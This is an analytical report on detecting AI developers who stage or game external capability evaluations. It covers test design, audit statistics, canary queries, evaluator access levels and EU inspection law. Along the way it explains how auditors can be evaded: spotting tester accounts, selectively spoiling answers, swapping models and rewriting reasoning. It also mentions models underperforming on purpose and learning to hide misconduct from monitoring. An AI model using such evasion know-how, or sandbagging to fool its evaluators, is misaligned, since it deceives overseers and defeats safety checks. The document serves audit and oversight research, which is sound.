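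A disguised test of dangerous capabilities also looks just like an attack to Marlow. Quill could leave a dated list of its accounts and planned requests with a lawyer before starting, so it can later prove what it was doing.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator can run them on its own computers without asking anyone. The developer receives no requests, so it can't recognise the evaluator's account or copy the test questions. For example, METR tested the two DeepSeek models without any company's involvement. The evaluator can also publish the fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test on exactly the same weights.

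The developer can still prepare before it publishes the model by training it on public benchmarks, and keeping the test secret won't undo that. It can also publish one version and sell or advertise another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. Results from testing the downloaded version apply only to that version. To extend them to a paid service, the evaluator needs an account with the service so that it can compare the two statistically.

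### What can give a tester away

Marlow could still trace an account with a new email address to Quill, because Quill's name may appear on the bank card or in the billing address. Marlow may also ask for identity documents before it gives access to its strongest model. Quill could ask a partner organisation to buy the access. Inventing a customer would be riskier, because it might break Marlow's terms of service and give Marlow grounds to dispute the result.

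The pattern of requests can identify a tester even if the payment doesn't. A programmer at work sends a request, reads the answer, asks for corrections and takes breaks. A test script might send 300 unrelated programs in an hour, all in the same format, and then send the whole set again. Quill could spread the programs over 20 accounts and 15 days, so that each account sends one a day. That would look much more natural, but a longer test gives Marlow more time to update the model partway through, and Quill would then be averaging the scores of two models.

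Well-known questions are probably the easiest clue for a developer to use, because it only has to search for their text. Artificial Analysis measures how many tokens models spend on reasoning with a set of 60 prompts, some from the public tests MMLU Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. It publishes the set, which lets other people repeat the measurement but would also let a developer find those prompts in its traffic, whatever name was on the account. Rewording the questions makes them harder to find but can change their difficulty, so Quill would have to give the reworded version to both endpoints.

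Marlow can mislead testers without identifying them accurately. Suppose five of its 100,000 accounts belong to testers, and it has a program that flags 80 per cent of testers and 1 per cent of ordinary customers. The program flags four testers and about 1,000 customers, so a flag is right only 0.4 per cent of the time. But Marlow could serve its better model to everyone flagged, which would mislead four of the five testers and increase its costs only slightly. To prevent this, testers have to look so much like ordinary customers that Marlow would need to flag a large share of its customers to catch them.

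### How many checks it takes to deter staging

A single anonymous check may well miss the staging. If each check exposes it with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ checks does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, ten checks expose the staging with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$.

Whether that is enough to deter Marlow depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let $g$ be the gain from staging that nobody detects, and $F$ the cost of getting caught. The expected profit from staging is

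$$(1-P)g - PF$$

This is negative, so staging stops paying, once

$$P > \frac{g}{g+F}$$

Putting the two results together gives the number of checks that Quill needs:

$$n > \frac{\ln(1+g/F)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

| Gain divided by cost, $g/F$ | Chance of detection needed | Checks needed when $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

If the penalty falls from the full gain to a tenth of the gain, Quill needs 11 checks instead of 4. A manageable number of extra checks can therefore make up for a weak penalty. The penalty may well be weak where no law applies. For example, when people noticed Meta's Maverick rating, the company got bad press and LMArena changed its rules.

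The calculation is only as good as the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Marlow has worked out which bank card Quill uses. If it has, no check will expose anything. If it hasn't, each check succeeds with probability 0.4. A single check still has a 0.2 chance overall, but ten checks now have a chance of

$$0.5 \times (1-0.6^{10}) \approx 0.50$$

and a thousand checks would do no better. Quill would gain more from a second card, or from a second organisation with its own accounts and questions, than from further checks of the same kind.

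False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they punish honest developers too. If an honest developer has a chance $q$ of having to pay $F$ anyway, staging stops paying only when

$$P > \frac{g+qF}{g+F}$$

Ten checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm about 40 per cent of the time. If Quill publishes every alarm, and the gain from staging a performance equals the penalty for being caught, the chance of detection needed to deter staging rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Quill should repeat any check that raises an alarm before accusing anyone.

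Nobody has measured $p$, $g$ or $F$ for AI developers, so Quill can't use the formulas to decide how many checks to buy. It has to look to other fields for evidence of how organisations behave when they know about an inspection.

### Hospitals during surprise inspections

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one for a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1.7 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

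According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, 7.03 per cent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. That is roughly one fewer death per 560 patients. The reduction was largest in major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues put the reduction there at 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. They found no significant change in admissions or length of stay, which counts against the idea that hospitals took fewer patients while the inspectors were there.

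The researchers don't know what the staff did differently. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, they suggest that people concentrate harder during intense observation, but think this needs further study. Jena told Medical Xpress that an inspection is "an enormous fire drill for hospitals" (*Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway*, 2017). He had thought it entirely possible that the distraction would make care worse.

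So the inspectors didn't see an ordinary week, even on a surprise visit. The hospitals couldn't prepare for the date, but the staff could see the inspectors once they arrived. The researchers had no comparison group of hospitals with announced inspections, so they couldn't tell whether the surprise prevented weeks of tidying up or made little difference.

The schedule also makes visits easier to predict as the window closes. The window from 18 to 36 months contains about 78 weeks. If every week is equally likely at the start, the chance of a visit in the first week is 1 in 78. A hospital still waiting with four weeks left has a 1 in 4 chance of a visit in the next week, and can reasonably start preparing. Inspectors could avoid this by giving every week the same 1 in 78 chance, however long the hospital had waited, but about 13 per cent of hospitals would then go more than three years without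 a visit. Quill faces the same choice. If it always buys anonymous access in the week after a release, Marlow will soon learn to behave well in that week.

### Air pollution every sixth day

American counties must keep fine particles in their air below a legal limit. Measuring is expensive, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites sample the air only every sixth day, and publishes the calendar before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to examine pollution on the other five days. The study covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

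On average, the air was 1.6 per cent cleaner on the monitored days. The gap was more than 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when it had been far below it.

Zou ruled out several innocent explanations. Sites that measured every day had no gap. When 490 of the sites that measured every sixth day closed, a gap of about 2.1 per cent disappeared, although the official calendar continued. More than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants had no gap either. They mostly followed the same calendar, but no legal limit depended on their readings. So the calendar didn't produce the gap unless somebody also had a reason to care about the readings.

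It's less clear who was responsible for the reductions. The many factories in a county would find it hard to coordinate such precise reductions by themselves. But local governments, which answer for breaches of the limit, were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning about bad air on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. The extra warnings numbered only about 100 out of 6,232, so they hint at how the gap arose but can't explain much of it.

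More frequent measurement seemed to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou still found signs of gaming at some of them. According to the agency's figures, sampling every day instead of every sixth day produced six times as many samples for about twice the annual cost per site, roughly $41,000 instead of $21,000.

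Local governments also operate many of the monitors, so they could skip measurements when they expect the air to get worse. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a method to detect this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. Missing data can mislead an AI evaluator in the same way. Suppose Marlow 4 can solve 186 of the 300 PatchTest programs, or 62 per cent, and Marlow's server returns an error on 30 of the programs it can't solve. If Quill leaves the errors out, the score becomes 186 out of 270, or 69 per cent. Quill should therefore report how many requests failed and retry them later.

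### What carries over to AI

Both studies are about people who changed their conduct when they knew about an inspection, and AI developers' staff could do the same. The most useful finding for AI is that the pollution gap was largest near the legal limit. Marlow has most to gain from staging when its model is close to the 70 per cent threshold in its safety policy, so Quill should use more of its anonymous checks on models that have just passed or just failed. Zou's satellite is also a good example of a second measurement. Quill's anonymous account does a similar job, but less reliably, because Marlow runs the servers that answer it, whereas no county could switch off the satellite.

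We can't use the sizes of these effects, such as the 1.6 per cent gap in air pollution, to estimate how often or how much developers stage tests.

Reacting also takes Marlow less effort. Hospital staff have to work harder for a week, and a county has to persuade thousands of drivers to leave their cars at home, but Marlow can switch models for one account and a single request by changing a setting. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Zou mentions, are a closer comparison. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution for as long as the test lasted, so regulators would still have got the wrong result if they had chosen the date at random.

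For that reason, an unannounced date does little by itself against a developer that controls the servers. Hiding the account and making the requests look ordinary does much more, but even that may fail if the model recognises the test, which can happen without anyone at Marlow knowing. A surprise date is more useful for checking the staff, such as whether engineers follow Marlow's security rules on an ordinary day. The hospital problem also applies here because everyone can see the visitor, so an evaluator who stays for months may learn more than one who arrives unexpectedly.

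### Unannounced inspections in European law

Quill can test only what Marlow offers or sells. Under two laws, public authorities in the European Union can also arrive uninvited.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) covers market surveillance, in which authorities check whether products comply with the law. Article 14 requires member states to give these authorities the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and enter business premises. It also lets them acquire samples, "including under a cover identity", and reverse-engineer them. Officials therefore have legal backing to pose as customers, which Quill does not have.

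Authorities must use these powers in proportion to the harm, and a member state may require them to get a court's approval first. Before an authority takes action against a company, it normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond. An AI developer could change its system in that time, so the official needs to save the system's answers beforehand.

Lawmakers wrote the regulation with physical goods in mind. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act extends it to the AI systems the Act covers and lets authorities conduct unannounced inspections and undercover sampling remotely. For a model behind an API, sampling would presumably mean opening an anonymous account and recording the model's answers.

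Article 60 of the AI Act covers "testing in real world conditions", in which a developer tries out a high-risk system on its intended task, outside the laboratory, before putting it on the market. A company might, for example, try an unfinished recruitment program on real job applications. Member states must give their authorities the power to inspect these trials without notice, on site or remotely. Article 76, the European Union's *Supervision of testing in real world conditions by market surveillance authorities* (2024), makes the same authorities responsible for ensuring that the trials comply with the Act. The inspector checks the developer's own trial and doesn't set the questions.

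Article 60 originally covered the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. In July 2026 the European Union extended it to high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I. The amendment replaced parts of the article's first two paragraphs and did not change the inspection power.

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), generally began to apply on 2 August 2026, and its inspection powers appear to apply from then. Most of the duties for high-risk systems that inspectors would enforce start later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment that delayed them, gives the delay as 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, which moves their starting dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, inspectors may be able to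 enter a developer's office but will have few of those duties to enforce.

Neither power would help much with Quill's evaluation. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for real-world testing. Running PatchTest on an unreleased model is laboratory testing, so Article 60 does not allow unannounced inspections of it. After the release, authorities can use Article 14 to look for breaches of the law, but an inflated PatchTest score in an advertisement, or a broken promise in Marlow's own safety policy, may not breach the AI Act. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission enforces with other powers.

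### Models that only the developer can reach

None of these methods lets an outsider test an unreleased closed model in secret, because Marlow has to open the account. Marlow could at least agree to standing access, where Quill would get an account as soon as training ended and could run the scored test on any day in the next two months, without Marlow knowing the date. Temporary preparation would then take more resources, but Marlow could still leave a special checkpoint on the account for the whole two months. Giving accounts to ten organisations, only one of which runs the scored test, would have a similar weakness, since Marlow could give all ten the same special checkpoint.

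Marlow would find it harder to stage the test if Quill's requests were mixed with those of Marlow's own engineers, who may use the new model in their work for weeks before customers do. Marlow would then have to give its engineers the special model too. But someone inside Marlow would have to arrange this, and Quill would have to trust that person to keep it secret.

Checks after release can also influence what Marlow does before it. If Marlow expects ten independent anonymous checks once the model is on sale, each with a 0.2 chance of exposing a substitution, it has a 0.89 chance of being caught if it gave Quill a better model than the one it sells. This deterrent works for an advertised score, which the product should match, but less well for a danger test, where Marlow can attribute a difference to the safeguards it added for the public.

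## Hiding the test questions inside an announced audit

In 2024, Japanese regulators used Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to check how well the company dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue. According to a Reuters report based on internal documents (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent advertisements, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted whatever looked like a scam.

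Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and on the last four days they found none. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't introduce the rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", according to a second reprint, Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

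Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. So the search results may have been accurate for those keywords. But the regulators were using them to judge scam advertising in general, and Meta had concentrated on the part it expected them to check. That fits the definition of staging even if no search result was false.

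Meta could do this because it ran the database and could see what people searched for. An AI developer is in the same position when an evaluator's questions arrive through an account it recognises. It can answer most questions honestly and alter only a few answers, without replacing the whole model. A surprise test would make this harder, but Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, write that regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit. European market surveillance authorities are a partial exception.

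Almost all the research on altered answers concerns fairness tests of classifiers, programs that answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to grant a loan. None of the studies below tests altered answers in a capability evaluation, so applying their findings to one is an inference.

### Why a single channel is not enough

Suppose a lender's program accepts 50 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, and the law requires the women's rate to be at least 80 per cent of the men's. The auditor sends applications through a connection the lender has set up for the audit. To pass, the lender has to show that it accepts 40 per cent of women, which it can do by changing about 32 per cent of the women's refusals (28 of every 88) to acceptances.

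Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with only this channel can't detect the deception. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The company knows the auditor's questions and how the auditor will calculate the result.
2. If its honest answers would pass, it gives them.
3. If they would fail, it looks for a set of answers that would pass. Such a set must exist, because a test that fails every possible set of answers could never clear anyone.
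4. The company gives those answers consistently, so the auditor sees just what a fair company would have shown.

Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can answer those in the same way.

They also give a theorem about how much manipulation this takes. Let $\gamma$ be the share of women's refusals that the company changes. The auditor is blind when $\gamma$ is at or above a limit $\gamma_0$. Smaller manipulations fail because they leave the company short of the 80 per cent rule. So $\gamma_0$ is the least the company has to lie, and nothing in the audit channel stops it from lying more. If $w$ and $m$ are the true acceptance rates for women and men, and we ignore sampling error, the limit is

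$$\gamma_0 = \frac{0.8\,m - w}{1-w}$$

For the lender this gives 0.28/0.88, or 32 per cent. The paper's formula differs and seems to contain a mistake. Its denominator includes $0.8 - 1/m$, which is always negative because $m$ can't exceed 1, so the limit would be negative too. The proof assumes a company that is already exactly at the 80 per cent line, and such a company doesn't need to lie. The paper's experiment doesn't depend on the formula. It used a program that predicts people's incomes, and the women's rate was 24 per cent of the men's. The program began to pass when the researchers changed about 32 per cent of the women's negative results.

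*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found the same blind spot by experiment. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes returned the answer to a different question. They then tested whether a detector could distinguish altered answers from honest ones. Given only the question and the yes-or-no answer, the detector did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many questions it had. It did better when it was also given the classifiers' internal values.

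An auditor can't count on cleverly chosen questions either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied a company that may change its model after the audit, as long as the new model repeats the answers the auditor has seen. If the company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats picking them at random, because the answer to one question doesn't limit the answers to the others. Large models tend to be this flexible.

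### A second, imperfect source

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues propose comparing the audit channel with a source that the company hasn't prepared for the auditor, such as the website its customers use. If both sources accept the same questions, a single difference in their answers exposes the company. Usually, though, the two require different information. An audit connection might require an applicant's gender, for example, while the public form requires only a name.

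The auditor can guess the missing information and allow for wrong guesses. Suppose the guesses are right with probability $p$. An honest company will then produce disagreements at a rate of $1-p$. If the company has altered a share $\gamma$ of the answers being compared, the rate becomes

$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

In the experiment, the researchers guessed gender from the last letter of French first names and were right 94.2 per cent of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about seven disagreements by chance, and the auditor would flag a company at about a dozen.

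The auditor detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons. With about 340, detection was practically certain, but fewer queries were left for measuring fairness. The formula predicts near-certain detection even with 127 if 32 per cent of all the compared answers are false. The observed rate was probably lower because the company changed only women's refusals, which are a minority of the comparisons. Detection also depended on how the company chose which answers to change, ranging from 37 to 80 per cent across four methods.

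The comparison works only if the company doesn't recognise the auditor on the public website and the auditor independently measures the error rate of its guesses. To avoid being recognised, the auditor needs the kind of anonymous account that Quill would use. If the company supplies the error rate, it can claim that the guesses are often wrong, and the auditor will then dismiss real disagreements as noise.

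### The auditor's own answers

*Robust ML Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, gives an auditor that can't get honest answers from a company a private set of examples with known correct answers, which the auditor collects itself. If the company's program makes more mistakes on these examples than good programs usually do, the auditor suspects that the company has changed its answers to look fair, since such changes tend to make some answers wrong.

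These examples have to stay secret. If the company knows them, and some set of answers looks both fair and accurate, it can give those answers. Even with secret examples, the method often failed. The researchers tested programs that classify photographs of celebrities or predict from census data whether someone has a job. A company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 examples, the amount it could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases, where the program decided whether the person in a photograph was smiling.

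That task was easy, so good programs made few mistakes and extra ones stood out. Altered answers are harder to spot on difficult tasks. This is a bad sign for capability tests, which are useful only if capable models still fail some tasks.

### How few answers have to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the smallest number of altered answers that would let an unfair company pass. They measure unfairness as the difference $d$ between the two groups' acceptance rates, and the company passes if the difference is no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's rate by 1/200. A change moves the rate most in the smaller group, which has $n_{\min}$ members, so the company must alter at least

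$$m = \lceil (d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min} \rceil$$

answers. The brackets mean rounding up. With 400 questions, 200 for each group, a company that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 has to alter only $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ of them. If the smaller group had just 40 questions, one would be enough.

A difference of 0.01 is well within chance error on 400 questions, so an honest company could also pass or fail by that much through luck. The dishonest company doesn't have to rely on luck, because it can see the questions, work out its score and make exactly the changes it needs to pass.

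### Canary queries

To catch altered answers, the auditor can plant canary queries, questions for which it already knows the system's real answer. It can get that answer by asking the public service the same question first. Godinot and colleagues also suggest having people label the questions, but labels give the correct answer rather than the system's own, and an honest system will sometimes make mistakes.

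Suppose the audit has $n$ questions, the company alters $m$ answers, and the auditor has planted $k$ canaries. Let $q$ be the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

If the company never recognises a canary ($q = 1$), an audit of 400 questions gives these results:

| Excess difference hidden | Answers altered | Chance that 20 canaries catch it | Canaries needed for a 95% chance |
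|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 10% | 598 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 40% | 119 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 64% | 59 |

Canaries are therefore good at exposing large deceptions but poor at exposing small ones near the tolerance. The figure of 598 exceeds the audit's 400 questions because the formula treats each canary as an independent draw, which allows the same question to be planted twice. Without repeats, the auditor would need 311 canaries. It would then already know the honest answers to more than three-quarters of the audit and have little need for the company's answers.

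### Retrieving answers without revealing the questions

Godinot and colleagues want to make the company alter more answers, so that a small number of canaries is more likely to hit one. Their protocol hides the real audit inside a much larger set of questions:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions, perhaps 2,000.
2. The company answers all of them and stores the answers.
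3. It sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored answers, which commits it to them.
4. The auditor picks 400 of the questions at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones it has picked.
5. The auditor calculates the result and checks the canaries.

The fourth step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without telling its owner which entry it is. Suppose the database holds the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. It sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The encryption allows the company to do arithmetic on numbers it can't read, so it multiplies each answer by the number in the same position and adds up the results:

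$$1\times 0 + 0\times 0 + 1\times 1 + 1\times 0 = 1$$

The total is the third answer, still encrypted, so only the auditor can read it. In the researchers' measurements, one retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

The company no longer knows which 400 answers will count, so it has to make the whole set of 2,000 look fair. To pass with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to alter

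$$m = \left\lceil\left(d - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}\right\rceil$$

answers, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the full set. The square root is a safety margin, which the company needs because a random sample may look less fair than the whole set.

The larger set doesn't make canaries more effective by itself. Their chance of success depends on the share of answers the company alters, and multiplying both the questions and the altered answers by five leaves that share unchanged. Only the safety margin increases it. Suppose the true difference is 0.06, the tolerance is 0.05, and both groups are the same size:

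| What the company does | Answers altered | Share altered | Chance that 20 canaries catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the 400 questions and reduces the difference to 0.05 | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Doesn't know the 400 and reduces the difference to 0.05 | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Doesn't know the 400 and removes the difference entirely | 60 of 2,000 | 3% | 46% |

In the second row, the company has only about an even chance of passing the fairness test, because the random sample is as likely to fall above the tolerance as below it. Altering more answers would improve its odds, but would also make the canaries more likely to expose the changes. The company could avoid both risks in an ordinary audit, but not under this protocol.

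### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied the protocol to programs trained on three datasets: credit-card defaults, reoffending by criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and hate speech on Twitter. They measured each program's real unfairness and assumed that the company wanted to hide half of it. The audit used half of the candidate questions. The detection rates come from the formulas above, with $q$ at 0.8, not from trials in which somebody tried to cheat. These are five of the seven results for 50 canaries:

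| Dataset and groups compared | Altered, ordinary audit | Altered, hidden audit | Detected, ordinary audit | Detected, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
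| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions nearly doubled the detection rate where it was low, but only to 2.8 per cent, which is very little protection. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the questions and the company had only a tiny difference to hide, so it had to alter very few answers.

Even the doubling depends on how cautious the company is. In all seven cases, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the researchers assumed that the company would remove the whole difference in the hidden audit, whereas it removed only half in the ordinary audit. Altering twice the share of answers explains the higher detection rates. A company willing to risk failing the fairness test could alter fewer answers, and the canaries would then do little better than in an ordinary audit.

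### Applying this to capability scores

The same calculation of how few answers have to change applies here. Suppose Marlow 4 can repair 216 of the 300 PatchTest programs, or 72 per cent. It has to spoil only six answers to get down to its 70 per cent threshold.

Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a program repair is easier to change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Marlow can easily break a good repair, but correcting a failed one requires a repair that works. On tasks like program repair, selective alteration therefore mainly threatens danger tests, where a developer wants a low score. Multiple-choice tests are more exposed, because a developer that knows the right answers can raise the score as well as lower it.

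Canaries are much weaker with models that write text, because the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose Quill has canaries that Marlow 4 always solves. If Marlow spoils six of the 216 successes, 58 canaries would have an 80 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled answer. If the model instead solves each canary only nine times out of ten, the same rate of spoiling would raise its failure rate from an honest 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Quill would then need about 2,500 attempts through each of two channels to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, at the usual rate of false alarms.

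Quill also has to know which tasks Marlow 4 can solve, and this is hard to find out before the release. It could use tasks that Marlow's previous model solved, since a newer model should usually solve them too. A failure on one of these would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything. Marlow might also recognise such tasks as easy and spoil only harder ones, which would lower $q$.

Private retrieval fits capability tests less well. Marlow would have to run the model on every candidate task, which costs little for a small classifier but a lot for a large model. A set of games five times as large might cost around $130,000 at ARC Prize's published cost for GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness. The protocol also gives the developer all the candidate questions and hides only which of them will count, so Quill could not reuse them as held-out questions in a later test.

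Tests in which a model acts over many steps are harder still, because what the model sees at each step depends on what it did earlier, so there is no fixed list of questions to answer in advance. Marlow could run every task from start to finish and store the complete records for Quill to choose from, but Quill would then have to trust Marlow to run the tasks properly. Such tests may also have only a few dozen tasks, so spoiling one result can lower the score by several points.

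Godinot and colleagues accept that a company can still adjust its answers across the whole candidate set. They consider running the model on encrypted questions a stronger solution, but too slow for most purposes today. A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot is more practical for a large model. It would stop the developer from spoiling particular answers, but not from loading a model that is weaker at everything.

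Comparing two channels carries over best because it needs only a second source of answers and a reasonable estimate of how often honest answers differ. After release, that source can be Quill's anonymous account or answers that customers have saved. A test for dangerous capabilities before release may have no second source, and a few spoiled answers would then look like ordinary failures.

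## The access an evaluator needs to notice staging

Before a release, Quill usually has only one source of answers, the account that Marlow set up for it. It can still ask for other evidence, such as the model's reasoning, access to train the model further and see whether this reveals hidden skills, or Marlow's records of the weeks before the test. Marlow supplies this evidence too, so its value depends on how hard it would be to fake.

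### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four colleagues, sorts access to a model into three levels. Black-box access includes questions and answers, but also earlier checkpoints, a version not trained to refuse, the model's raw reasoning and a way to switch off the safety filters. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, some of the model's internal activity and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access adds all the internal activity, the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output) and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses.

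Charnock and colleagues mainly want to stop evaluators from missing dangerous capabilities, and they say little about dishonest developers. The table below applies their categories to Marlow by inference.

| What Quill receives | Staging it could expose | What Marlow could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Obvious tampering, such as errors on selected tasks | Spoil answers or supply a weaker model |
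| A version without safeguards | Refusals that look like inability | Remove the skill from that version too |
| Raw reasoning | A correct solution followed by a broken answer | Rewrite the reasoning |
| Log-probabilities | Words that the model would hardly ever have chosen | Falsify the numbers |
| Fine-tuning | A skill that earlier training suppressed | Supply a model that never had the skill |
| Internal activity | Answers that don't match the computation | Supply a different model with its own genuine activity |
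| Training records and internal results | Special training, rejected versions, higher scores | Leave records out |

Suppose again that Marlow's server spoils six correct repairs. They look like ordinary failures if Quill sees only the answers, but with the raw reasoning, Quill may find that the model worked out the right repair and then apparently submitted a different one. To hide this, Marlow would have to rewrite the reasoning too, although another language model could do most of that work. Evaluators also need software to read reasoning in bulk, but an automated monitor used by METR caught only 79 per cent of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about underperforming on purpose.

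Log-probabilities would make small edits visible. If Marlow breaks a repair by changing one symbol, the model might have given that symbol a log-probability of −9, or a chance of about 1 in 8,000. One such symbol would not prove staging, because long answers contain a few unlikely choices, but six failed repairs that each went wrong at such an unlikely symbol would be much harder to explain by chance.

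Fine-tuning is useful when the developer has altered the model itself. Suppose Marlow trained its model, Marlow 4, to fail at finding faults, and the model scores 45 per cent on PatchTest. Quill fine-tunes it on 50 solved examples, and the score rises to 74 per cent. The examples might have restored a suppressed skill or taught a new one. Quill can check by fine-tuning a public model that also starts at 45 per cent on the same examples. If that model reaches only 48 per cent, Marlow 4 probably already had the skill.

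Even white-box access doesn't rule out model substitution. If Marlow connects Quill to a smaller model, the internal activity will be genuine and match the answers. Quill could rule out tampering with individual answers by running the weights on its own machines, but developers are most reluctant to hand over weights. Charnock and colleagues describe white-box access through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. This is safer for Marlow, but Quill must again trust Marlow's servers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

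### Access to the developer's records

Marlow's training records might reveal where a weakened checkpoint came from. They might show a short extra training job that began from the main model ten days before Quill's test, or 20 trained versions when Marlow had mentioned only one. They could also show that PatchTest's questions were in the training data. Charnock and colleagues include controlled searches of training data in their fullest level of disclosure. These searches would let Quill look for particular questions without reading the rest of the data.

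Internal test results would help with the weak-harness problem. At the lowest level of disclosure, Marlow would answer yes or no when Quill asks whether Marlow's own tests contradict Quill's result. At the highest, Marlow would provide full reports and transcripts, in which Quill could find the 76 per cent that Marlow's engineers got with a better harness.

Evaluators rarely get this much access. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that appeared to have disclosed its training data beyond what they classify as the minimal level. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received versions of the model with and without safeguards, raw reasoning, and written answers to questions. Together, these amount to black-box access and limited information. METR warned that future models might merely learn to hide misconduct from OpenAI's monitoring. It called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment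 evaluation paradigm" because checking it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Can more data or computing power replace access?

If Marlow refuses deeper access, Quill could ask more questions or use a more powerful detector. Neither helped in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation experiment when the detector saw only yes-or-no answers, so they also measured how much each further level of access improved detection. Their simulated developer replaced a classifier's answer with its answer to another question. To make the swap hard to spot, they chose the most similar question that the classifier answered the opposite way with about the same confidence. They trained the detectors on about 1,050 classifiers and tested them on others.

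Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector could see | Average effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| The yes-or-no answer | 0.50 in total |
| The classifier's raw score as well | +0.08 |
| The last hidden layer as well | +0.06 |
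| The middle hidden layer as well | Almost none |
| The first hidden layer as well | +0.05 |

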